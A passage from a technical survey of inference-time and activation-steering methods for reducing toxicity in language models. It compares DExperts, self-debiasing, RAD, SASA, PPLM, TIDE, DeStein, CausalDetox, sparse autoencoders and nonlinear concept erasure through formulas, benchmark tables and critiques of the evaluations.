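Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments from Jigsaw's human-labelled data that at least half the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. With α set to 2, they generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective.

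| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
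| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |

The expert alone reduced toxicity only a little, even though its training data contained no comments that anyone had labeled toxic. Most of the effect came from the contrast with the anti-expert. Small experts removed slightly more toxicity than large ones, so a large model can be steered with small ones.

The method needs little data. It matched GeDi after training on about 650 toxic comments for roughly three minutes on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, although OpenAI's interface gave them only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The toxicity probability fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

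The experts' training labels and the toxicity scores both came from Jigsaw, so the human evaluation matters. Three crowdworkers compared each of 960 pairs of continuations. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. The gap is much smaller than the table might suggest, but the table shows the worst of 25 continuations, while the crowdworkers saw single continuations, most of which were probably harmless with or without steering.

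DExperts must run two extra models for every token. Generating a continuation took 0.19 seconds with small experts and 0.33 with large ones, compared with 0.09 for GPT-2 alone, 0.28 for GeDi and over 25 for PPLM. A negative α makes the text more toxic, a misuse that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Self-debiasing: comparing a model with itself

All these methods need labelled examples and a second model trained on them. Asking the main model to be polite requires neither, but it can backfire with a base model. Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, gave GPT-2 Large 1,199 prompts that strongly provoke toxic text. Without steering, 51.9% of its continuations were toxic. When they added a line before each prompt announcing polite and respectful language, the figure rose to 58.4%. They suspect that such announcements often precede rude text on the web.

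Schick, Udupa and Schütze had already turned the idea around in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021). Their method runs the model once on the ordinary prompt and once with a description of the unwanted behaviour in front, which encourages that behaviour. It then penalises the tokens that the description makes more probable. If q(w) is the probability with the description, the formula is:

new p(w) ∝ p(w) × exp(−λ × max(0, q(w) − p(w)))

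Suppose the description raises the probability of "idiots" from 0.2 to 0.5. With λ at 10, the method multiplies the word's original probability by exp(−3), or about 0.05. A token whose probability stays the same or falls gets no penalty. Self-debiasing requires no training, but each description requires another run of the main model, which is usually the model that takes the most compute. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* reports that the method reduces bias without eliminating it.

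It is also weaker than methods with trained helpers. On the same 1,199 prompts, Wang and Demberg measured these results:

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 51.9% | 27.5 |
| Self-debiasing | 27.8% | 39.3 |
| DExperts | 9.8% | 40.5 |
| GeDi | 8.2% | 50.5 |

In *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023) rescored the methods on 10,000 toxic prompts after the Perspective toxicity scorer had changed. Self-debiasing lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.66 to 0.56, and DExperts lowered it to 0.38. GeDi did slightly better than DExperts, the reverse of the 2021 result, but this comparison used toxic prompts and only one continuation for each.

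Self-debiasing has the advantage that the description can name something other than toxicity. Wang and Demberg used a description of discrimination and tested the method on CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs such as "My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" and the same sentence about a dad. They measured the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, where 50 is ideal. For race, the figure fell from 62.2 to 54.8. For gender it fell only from 59.2 to 56.9, for disability it did not change, and for nationality it rose from 47.8 to 54.7, further from 50 than before. Only the change for race was statistically significant. A written description can therefore reduce a model's preference for stereotypes that contain no rude words, but it did so unreliably in this test.

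### RAD and SASA: adding a score to the logits

Deng and Raffel return to a trained scorer in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), or RAD. Their reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, estimates how much of the desired attribute a text has. RAD adds this reward, r(w), to the logits of the k most probable tokens:

new logit = z(w) + β × r(w)

This method multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × r(w)), whereas FUDGE multiplies it by the score itself. As in FUDGE, the reward model learns to judge unfinished text during training. The main saving in computation comes from using a reward model that reads in one direction only. Its results for earlier tokens don't change when a token is added, so it can reuse them and process only the new token.

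Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, do without a second model. Their method, SASA, takes its score from the main model's own representation of the text, in four steps:

1. Run about two million labelled comments through the main model and keep the vector at the last token of each.
2. Compute the average vector of the non-toxic comments, μ₁, and of the toxic ones, μ₂, along with Σ, which describes how the vectors spread around these averages.
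3. Draw a flat boundary through the midpoint of the two averages, b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2, at right angles to the direction v = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2.
4. During generation, add each candidate token to the text, compute the new vector g, and measure how far it lies on the non-toxic side: m(w) = v · (g − b) / ‖v‖.

A softmax turns these distances into scores π(w) that add up to 1, and the new logit is z(w) + β × π(w). Ko and colleagues point out that RAD uses the same formula. They prove that, for a given β, the resulting next-token probabilities optimally balance a high average score against closeness to the original probabilities. The proof covers one token at a time and takes the scores as given, so it does not show that the boundary is in the right place.

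Both methods were tested on the prompts that had made every model in the original RealToxicityPrompts study produce toxic text. Without either method, Llama-2-7b, a base model from 2023, generated 25 continuations per prompt, and at least one was toxic for 97.4% of the prompts. RAD reduced this to 49.9% and SASA to 44.7%, while perplexity rose from 5.3 to just over 7 with both. On non-toxic prompts, SASA again reduced toxicity more, but RAD's text had lower perplexity.

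SASA did even better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from 2024, where the figure fell from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes a model's representations more informative about toxicity. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the same model separates toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly. However, the two Llama models differ in many ways besides alignment.

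Ko and colleagues also combined SASA with a ban on 403 offensive words. On Llama-2, adding the ban lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. Much of the toxicity score that remained with SASA alone therefore depended on a short list of words.

Their comparison with older methods is less reliable. For GPT-2 Large, it lists DExperts with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.201, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 0.314 in 2021. The perplexity is 32.41 in both, which suggests that somebody rescored the same texts with a newer version of Perspective. The comparison also lists unsteered GPT-2 with a perplexity of 6.62, against 25.45 in 2021, so its perplexities don't all seem to come from the same procedure.

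SASA raised Llama-2's running time from 2.9 to 3.1 hours, and RAD raised it to 5.6 hours. But RAD's design depends on reusing earlier computations to save work, and Ko and colleagues ran it without that reuse.

### One notation for several methods

Many of these formulas are variations on a single sum. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) use a letter such as M for the list of log-probabilities that a model gives to all possible next tokens. Adding two lists multiplies the probabilities, and subtracting one steers the text away from that model's preferences. They then divide the total by the sum of the weights given to the language models and apply the softmax.

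| Method | As a sum | Extra work for each token |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | M + C | A classifier scores up to 200 candidates |
| GeDi | M + ωC | A small language model runs twice |
| DExperts | M + α(m⁺ − m⁻) | Two small language models run once each |
| PREADD | M − λM_toxic | The main model runs a second time |

Dekoninck and colleagues write FUDGE, DExperts and PREADD as sums, and GeDi's formula has the same form. In these sums, C is the logarithm of a classifier's scores, and M_toxic is the main model with a prompt that encourages toxicity. PREADD is related to self-debiasing and penalises or rewards every token in proportion. RAD nearly fits the same form, but it adds the reward itself rather than its logarithm.

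The notation lets readers interpret the strength settings without Bayes' rule. Each weight sets how close the final probabilities should be to those of one model, or how far away if the weight is negative. The notation also makes new combinations easy to write. Subtracting M_toxic affects every token, including those unrelated to toxicity. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore define a union of two models, which takes the higher of their two probabilities for each token. The formula M − λ union(M_toxic, M) penalises only tokens that the toxic prompt makes more probable, and leaves the others in their original proportions.

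To test this, they had models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. With Llama-2-13b, average toxicity was 0.288 without steering, 0.251 with self-debiasing, 0.234 with FUDGE, 0.208 with PREADD and 0.201 with the union. Adding a toxicity classifier to the union lowered it to 0.172. GPT-4, judging both toxicity and relevance, preferred the union's reply only slightly more often than PREADD's (40% of cases versus 38%).

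A sum of several models normally takes several times as long to compute as a single model. Dekoninck and colleagues shorten this with speculative sampling, in which part of the formula proposes a few tokens and the remaining models check them in a single run. The rule for rejecting proposals ensures that the final text follows the same probabilities as without speculative sampling. For one formula with four models, this cut the number of runs per token from 4 to 1.44 and the time from 97 to 46 milliseconds. It doesn't speed up classifiers, which still have to run at every step.

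### The 2026 replication and implied toxicity

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (May 2026) repeated part of the DExperts experiment and added a test of implied toxicity. They steered GPT-2 Small with the original small experts and generated one continuation of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They lowered α from 2 to 1.5 because the text had become repetitive.

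On a subset of RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2% of the unsteered continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, and none did with DExperts. The improvement on the 2021 result is smaller than it appears, because an 11.8% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts corresponds to only about 0.5% per attempt, if all prompts carry the same risk. At that rate, a test with one attempt per prompt will find very few failures.

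When Surana and colleagues then used prompts from ToxiGen and allowed 30 tokens, 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic. The failures included stereotypes presented as statistics, coded language, and compliments that imply something demeaning. Surana and colleagues call the difference a "robustness gap" and attribute it to the anti-expert, which was trained on openly toxic comments and too few subtly toxic ones.

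The explanation is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Surana and colleagues report no result for unsteered GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so it is unclear how much DExperts helped. If unsteered GPT-2 would have produced 10% toxic text, DExperts removed most of it, but if the rate would have been 2%, it removed hardly any. The longer continuations also gave the model more chances to produce toxic text. Most importantly, the scores came from Perspective, which often misses implied insults. The true failure rate may therefore be well above 1.5%, and some of the continuations that passed on RealToxicityPrompts may have been insulting too.

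Generation took ten times as long with DExperts, 2.0 seconds instead of 0.2, but Liu and colleagues had measured only a doubling with small experts, so the implementation may account for much of the reported slowdown. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds, which Surana and colleagues interpret as extra effort on difficult prompts. But DExperts does the same computation for every token, however difficult the prompt, and generating 30 tokens instead of 20 would by itself raise the time from 2.0 seconds to about 3.

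Surana and colleagues propose training the anti-expert on ToxiGen but did not test this. In principle it could help with the sentence about the students, because a score that took the earlier words into account could be low for "noisy" after "The foreign students next door are" and high after "The pipes next door are". But it would still miss differences between groups. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, DExperts lowered toxicity the most but widened the gap between groups.

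## Changing the model's internal states during generation

The methods in the previous section adjust a model's logits after the model has computed them. Other methods change the activations from which the model computes the logits, and one such change can affect many words at once. Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards science by changing its activations to raise the probability of a list of scientific words. The resulting text also contained related words from outside the list, such as "philosophers". Across seven topics, human readers judged 47% of the texts to be on topic, compared with 36% for a method that used the word lists to re-weight the next-token probabilities directly.

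### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

For every token it reads, each layer of GPT-2 computes two vectors, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the values using those weights. The program stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Earlier text affects later predictions only through these vectors, so PPLM changes them without changing the model's parameters.

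For each new token, PPLM goes through four steps:

1. Run the model as usual, and have a small classifier estimate the probability that the text will be non-toxic once the next token is added.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every number in the stored keys and values, how much a small increase would raise the logarithm of that probability.
3. Shift the stored vectors a short way in the direction of the gradient. Repeat the first three steps between 3 and 10 times.
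4. Recompute the next-token probabilities from the shifted vectors, blend them with the original ones, and draw a token.

If H stands for the stored vectors and ΔH for the total shift so far, each repetition makes this update:

ΔH ← ΔH + α × ∇ log P(attribute | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log P(attribute | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here ∇ is the gradient, α sets the step size, and γ controls how much the method evens out differences in the gradient's length.

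Following the classifier alone soon leads to unrealistic text, so PPLM has two safeguards. It adds a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical. The penalty holds the shifted model's predictions near the original ones. PPLM then blends the shifted probability p̃ of each token with its original probability p:

new p ∝ p̃^g × p^(1−g)

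Dathathri and colleagues found that values of g between 0.8 and 0.95 work well. Suppose the shift raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.2. With g at 0.9, blending reduces it to about 0.12 before rescaling. The original model still has some influence, but at these settings the shifted model has much more.

The repeated updates make PPLM slow. An ordinary model needs one forward pass per token, whereas PPLM needs several, each followed by a backward pass to compute the gradient.

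The safeguards do not fully protect fluency either. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment, the share of texts with the intended sentiment rose from 19% to 40%, but human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Perplexity hardly changed (42.1 before and 41.8 after), so it did not reflect the decline that readers noticed. Generating several texts, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one with the best classifier score raised fluency to 3.29 and the share with the intended sentiment to 74%, but made an already slow method slower.

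For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on Jigsaw's data. They tested PPLM on strings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output from GPT-2, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. When the prompt was just the name of a group, toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for Asian people and from 12% to 4% for Jewish people, but rose from 8% to 10% for Black people. PPLM seems to have had almost no effect on ordinary non-toxic prompts. *From Black Box to Controller* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists its expected maximum toxicity as 0.520, against 0.527 for unsteered GPT-2.

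### TIDE: finding a direction by trial

PPLM needs a classifier with a computable gradient, so it can't use Perspective and similar services, which return only a score. Saglam and Kalogerias's TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings) estimates the gradient from scores alone. TIDE changes only the prompt's embeddings. It adds random noise to them, lets the model complete each noisy version, and scores the completions for toxicity. It then moves the embeddings away from the noise that raised the score and towards the noise that lowered it.

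Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity of the completion. The estimated gradient is:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

Each Uᵢ is a fresh set of random numbers, one for every number in X. N is the number of noisy versions, and μ sets the strength of the noise.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the prompt is a single number, its completion has a toxicity score of 0.80, and μ is 0.1. Noise of +1 lowers the score to 0.70, which contributes (−0.10 / 0.1) × 1 = −1. Noise of −0.5 raises it to 0.84, which contributes (0.04 / 0.1) × (−0.5) = −0.2. The average, −0.6, is the gradient estimate. Because it is negative, toxicity should fall as the number grows, so TIDE increases the number.

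The noise has to be fairly strong because the toxicity score does not change smoothly with the embeddings. A tiny change usually leaves the completion as it was, while a slightly larger one replaces a word and makes the score jump. Averaging over many noisy versions smooths out these jumps. The theory bounds the estimator's error only if the score itself is smooth, which Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge they cannot check.

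Three further rules keep the embeddings from drifting into regions the model never encountered in training:

- TIDE rescales g to length 1, so every step has the same size η: X ← X − η × g / ‖g‖.
- If the cosine similarity between the new embeddings and the original ones falls below 0.2, TIDE moves them back to that limit. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so the limit is a loose one.)
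- TIDE stops as soon as the completion scores below 0.5, and after ten steps at most.

When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the altered embeddings back into tokens, they recovered the original prompt exactly in every trial. The shifts were too small to turn any token into another, but they still changed what the model wrote.

It's less clear how much the estimated direction matters. GPT-2 Large uses 1,280 numbers per embedding, so a ten-token prompt has 12,800, and TIDE estimates the direction from only eight noisy versions of the prompt per step. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a rough direction is enough. But some of the benefit may come from repeated attempts, since a procedure that keeps altering the prompt until the output scores well enough will often succeed whichever direction it takes. A comparison with random steps under the same stopping rule would separate the two explanations.

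#### The comparison on 1,199 challenging prompts

Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE with several older methods on GPT-2 Large, using the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The model generated three continuations of each prompt. The table gives the highest toxicity score of the three, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. For RAD and SASA, β is the strength setting.

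| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 62.1% | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.062 | 0.5% | 35.79 |

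RAD can reach a lower average toxicity than TIDE, but only at a higher perplexity. When both have a perplexity of about 5.5, TIDE's average maximum toxicity is 0.156 and RAD's is 0.209. On Llama 3.1-8B, the two nearly tie at a perplexity of 5.2, with 0.184 for TIDE and 0.194 for RAD.

The temperature in this test was only 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable token almost every time. The low temperature explains the low perplexities and puts some of the older methods at a disadvantage. SASA and DExperts had both removed much of the toxicity in earlier tests with more random sampling. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at 0.1 the probabilities are so concentrated on one token that SASA's adjustments rarely change which token is chosen. The test shows that SASA is a poor choice for nearly deterministic generation, but doesn't refute its earlier results.

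Three continuations also give a model fewer chances to produce toxic text than the usual 25. In a second test with 25 continuations at a temperature of 1, unsteered GPT-2 Large had an average maximum toxicity of 0.912. SASA lowered it to 0.448, RAD to 0.366 and TIDE to 0.324, though TIDE had the highest perplexity of the three. With TIDE, no prompt had a toxic continuation, compared with 22.6% of prompts with RAD. This is surprising because TIDE's stopping rule in this test checked only the average score of eight completions, and a low average does not rule out a toxic text among 25 others. TIDE also took much more computation because it generated and scored 72 completions at every step.

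The most important limit is that Perspective supplied both the scores that TIDE minimised and the scores in the table. TIDE's very low share of toxic prompts partly reflects its stopping rule, which uses the same scorer and threshold of 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the low-temperature texts with Detoxify, the downloadable classifier, and compared TIDE with RAD at a similar perplexity. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE still scored lower than RAD, 0.114 to 0.121, but the gap had shrunk from 0.053 to 0.007. On Llama 3.1-8B, TIDE scored 0.123 and RAD 0.127, while on Qwen3-4B TIDE had a clear lead, 0.091 to 0.237. Both scorers reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, so they may share some mistakes.

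TIDE averaged 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large and 9.0 on Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 0.6 and 1.0 for RAD. Half of TIDE's prompts on GPT-2 Large took less than 1.7 seconds, but a few difficult ones raised the average. TIDE also needs a toxicity scorer every time it generates text.

### Steering vectors

Both PPLM and TIDE search for a new shift each time they run. A steering vector is a shift that one computes in advance and then adds to the model's activations whenever it generates text. The method depends on the idea that a network represents some concepts as directions. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" points roughly the same way as the difference for other male and female pairs. If toxicity also has a direction, one can find it by averaging:

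z = average of (h(non-toxic text) − h(toxic text))

new h = h + α × z

Here h is an activation and α is the strength. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (2, 1) on toxic texts and (0, 2) on non-toxic texts, then z is the second average minus the first, or (−2, 1). With α at 0.5, an h of (3, 0) becomes (3, 0) + 0.5 × (−2, 1) = (2, 0.5). This addition needs no gradient or second model.

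*DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) built such vectors for GPT-2 Large from the model's own text. The researchers generated 10,000 texts without a prompt and kept the 500 with the highest toxicity scores from Perspective. GPT-4 then rewrote each one to say the same thing in a "non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner". The researchers kept the pairs whose two versions had similar probabilities under the model, so that the vector would not also capture a difference in fluency. They then put a short cue about toxicity or its absence in front of each text.

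The vector still contains anything else that GPT-4 systematically changed. Because the instruction asked for positive rewrites, the vector probably pushes the model towards cheerfulness as well as away from insults. If GPT-4 also replaced dialect with standard English, the vector would push the model towards standard English too.

DeStein applies a separate vector to each attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens, and each layer has several working in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish toxic from non-toxic texts, and multiplied the strength for that head by the classifier's accuracy:

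new h = h + accuracy × α × z

Heads that carry more information about toxicity therefore get stronger steering. But even a head with no such information gets about half the full strength, because guessing between two equally common classes is right half the time.

Toxification reversal, which Leong and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes a new steering direction for each prompt. It runs the model with a prefix that encourages toxic text and again with one that discourages it, then uses the difference between the activations to steer away from toxicity. This resembles self-debiasing, except that it compares activations instead of next-token probabilities. The direction is tailored to the prompt, but the extra runs take time.

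Li and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 prompts, half of them toxic, with 25 continuations each. They rescored the prompts with the version of Perspective then in use.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.557 | 56.7% | 27.3 | none |
| Toxification reversal | 0.360 | 23.5% | 40.7 | 73% |
| DExperts | 0.270 | 8.9% | 74.4 | 246% |
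| DeStein | 0.203 | 6.1% | 37.8 | 14% |

DeStein reduced toxicity the most and slowed generation the least, but it was less effective on larger models. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.539 to 0.296 on LLaMA2-7B, but only from 0.622 to 0.437 on OPT-6.7B, where perplexity doubled. On LLaMA2-7B, toxification reversal reduced toxicity less than DeStein did and raised perplexity from 17.7 to 84.0.

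Saglam and Kalogerias tested both DeStein and toxification reversal on GPT-2 Large at low temperature. DeStein's average maximum toxicity was 0.116, lower than TIDE's, but its perplexity was 8.72, more than twice that of the unsteered model. Toxification reversal had a toxicity of 0.334 and a perplexity of 6.63. RAD, which Li and colleagues did not include in their comparison, came close to DeStein's toxicity at 0.134 and had a lower perplexity of 7.21. DeStein therefore removes a lot of toxicity with little compute, but it is probably not the method that best preserves fluency.

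### Choosing which attention heads to steer

A classifier may detect toxicity from an attention head's output even if the head doesn't cause the model to write toxic text. The head might, for instance, track a topic that often comes up in insults. Steering it would disturb the text without much benefit. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the heads that cause toxic output and steer only those.

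Their criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Let Z be a feature of a head's output that is either present or absent. The criterion is the probability that the text would be toxic with the feature and non-toxic without it:

PNS = P(toxic if Z is present, and non-toxic if Z is absent)

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound from labelled examples. They train a small network to summarise all the heads' outputs in 32 numbers, which should capture what the heads have in common, such as topic and style. A linear model then predicts the toxicity label from this summary and one head's output. A head gets a high score if its output helps to predict toxicity after the model accounts for the shared factors.

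"Causal" is a strong word for this procedure, because the scores come from patterns in labelled texts and are right only if the 32 numbers capture everything that matters. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully identified the causes, but they offer supporting evidence from an experiment in which they masked more and more of the chosen heads.

They tested the method on small chat models, including Llama-3-8B. They took prompts from ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, which contain implied toxicity, and from ParaDetox, which contains openly toxic sentences. The comparison method also adds mean-difference vectors, but selects attention heads by classifier accuracy. They scored the output with Detoxify.

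| Source of the prompts | Llama-3-8B, unsteered | Heads chosen by accuracy | CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| ParaDetox | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |

Steering with either set of heads reduces toxicity, but heads chosen by the causal criterion reduce it slightly more than heads chosen by accuracy. This held for all four models and all three collections, which is fairly good evidence that the advantage is real. The largest gain Wang and colleagues report, 5.34%, is a difference of 0.0534 between two scores on Qwen-7B, or about 12% in relative terms. Selecting heads by the causal criterion was also seven times faster.

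The human evaluation is too small to be conclusive. Two annotators rated 60 sampled texts from Llama-3-8B without knowing which method produced each one. Average toxicity was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with heads chosen by accuracy and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The gap between the last two equals about one toxic text in fifty. Detoxify may also have missed polite insults in the output, especially for the two collections of implied toxicity.

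Wang and colleagues also made the vector depend on the input. For each prompt, their method finds the most similar training examples, averages the activation differences of those examples, and mixes the result with the general vector:

v = 0.75 × v(similar examples) + 0.25 × v(all examples)

The idea is that different kinds of toxic text may need different corrections. With 256 similar examples, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 0.183 to 0.173, while perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8. With only 64, toxicity was 0.236, much worse than with the general vector. The least specific setting tested gave the best result, so the evidence for tailoring the vector to each prompt is weak. Searching for similar examples also adds a delay.

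The strength setting matters more than either refinement. On ParaDetox, steering 72 heads of Llama-3-8B at twice the usual strength cut toxicity to 0.011 but also lowered the fluency rating from 1.47 to 0.45 out of 2. The change was even more abrupt in Mistral-7B, where raising the strength from 2 to 5 on 18 heads lowered toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046 but raised perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8.

Wang and colleagues also used their criterion to train the selected heads further. This lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 0.250 to 0.220 without steering, and to 0.169 with it.

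### Sparse autoencoders

An activation in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers but has to represent far more than 768 concepts, so the concepts overlap. A mean-difference vector for toxicity will therefore also affect other concepts. Sparse autoencoders are networks designed to separate the overlapping concepts. An encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, represents something a person can recognise, such as email addresses.

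Chen and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-2 Small's sixth layer, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card. To detoxify the model, they ran toxic and non-toxic comments from Jigsaw's data through it and counted how often each of the autoencoder's features was active. They selected the features that were active more often in the non-toxic comments, set each one to its average value, and used the decoder to turn these values into a shift in the activations.

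The shift is the same for every token, so it is still a steering vector. But Chen and colleagues build it from selected features, which lets them leave out features that are equally common in both kinds of comment.

Chen and colleagues report that expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.069, and toxicity probability from 52% to 0.8%. They warn that the models in their comparison differ in size, but a bigger problem is probably that the baselines seem to come from another model and an older, stricter version of Perspective. Their figures for unsteered GPT-2 Small are exactly those that Liu and colleagues published for GPT-2 Large in 2021, and the figures for DExperts match too. The steered model's perplexity is 11.56, less than half the baseline's, which also suggests that the procedures differed. The method may well reduce toxicity, but these numbers are not a reliable measure of how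 much.

In the sentiment experiments, steering worked best in layers 6 to 8 of 12, while steering in the earliest layers made the model repeat negative words such as "stupid".

Repetition is a common fault when the same push acts on every token. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found it when steering Google's Gemma-2 models towards step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, where constant steering could produce "Since Since Since". Xie's remedy is to weaken the push as the text grows:

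αₜ = α × (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

Here t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k set how quickly the push fades. Fading suits reasoning, where a good start may be enough, but it would be riskier for detoxification, since an insult can come at the end of a long reply.

Xie also found that some of the most active features represented punctuation and other things unrelated to the task. Individual features did better than mean-difference vectors in mathematics but much worse at making a model write in JSON, a data format, where the best single feature succeeded 44% of the time and the mean-difference vector 98%. Whether separating the features helps therefore depends on the task, and neither of these tasks involved toxicity.

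### Nonlinear concept erasure

A mean-difference vector can also fail because of how the activations are arranged. If the toxic activations form a ring centered on a cluster of non-toxic ones, both groups have the same average, so the vector is zero even though a curved boundary would separate them perfectly. Linear concept erasure, which removes information about a concept from activations, has a similar weakness, since a nonlinear classifier can often recover the concept afterwards.

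Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, remove the concept with an autoencoder whose decoder also receives the label. The encoder turns an activation x into a new vector e(x). The decoder d then has to reconstruct x from e(x) and the label c, which is "toxic" or "non-toxic" here. Training minimises this sum:

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ × dependence between e(x) and c

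The second term uses a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if e(x) and c are independent, so it pushes information about toxicity out of e(x). The first term keeps the other information in e(x), because the decoder needs it for the reconstruction. The decoder receives the label separately, so e(x) doesn't need to contain it.

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and e(x) is fully independent of the label, e(x) contains all the information in x except information about the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, an assumption they call idealised. This is hard to accept for toxicity, since insults are more common in quarrels than in recipes. Training on a finite set of examples also doesn't guarantee perfect reconstruction or full independence from the label.

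They tested erasure itself by removing gender from short biographies. A classifier could then identify gender in only about 56% of cases, roughly chance, while another could still identify the person's profession in 74%. With the best earlier method, at the same level of erasure, the classifier could identify profession in 61%.

The autoencoder can also steer, because one can give the decoder a different label. Replacing the whole activation with the decoder's output at every token would let small reconstruction errors accumulate, so Simai and colleagues add only the difference between two outputs:

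new h = h + β × [d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)]

Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this shift depends on the activation h. The method applies it at the last layer, just before the model computes the logits. The logits are a linear function of that activation, so the shift adds a score to every token's logit. This makes the method similar to RAD, except that the score comes from the autoencoder.

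The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B with RealToxicityPrompts and also measured how similar each continuation was to its prompt. Strong steering can make a model change the subject, which lowers toxicity and may not affect perplexity much, so the experiments compared the methods at strengths that kept this similarity about equal. Activation addition is an ordinary steering vector, while MiMiC also adjusts how the activations spread around their average.

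| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Activation addition, weaker | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC, weaker | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Nonlinear steering, weaker | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation addition, stronger | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| MiMiC, stronger | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 |
| Nonlinear steering, stronger | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |

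Nonlinear steering has the lowest perplexity at both strengths, but only by a small margin. At the weaker setting, an ordinary steering vector cut toxicity by more than half, and the autoencoder cut it by only 0.002 more. As all three methods removed more toxicity, they also moved the text further from its prompt, so part of the reduction may come from the model writing about something else.

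## Training models to write less toxic text

Steering during generation takes extra computation for every text, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out. Training changes the weights instead. Developers can choose or label the pretraining text, or train the base model further after pretraining.

### Filtering the pretraining data

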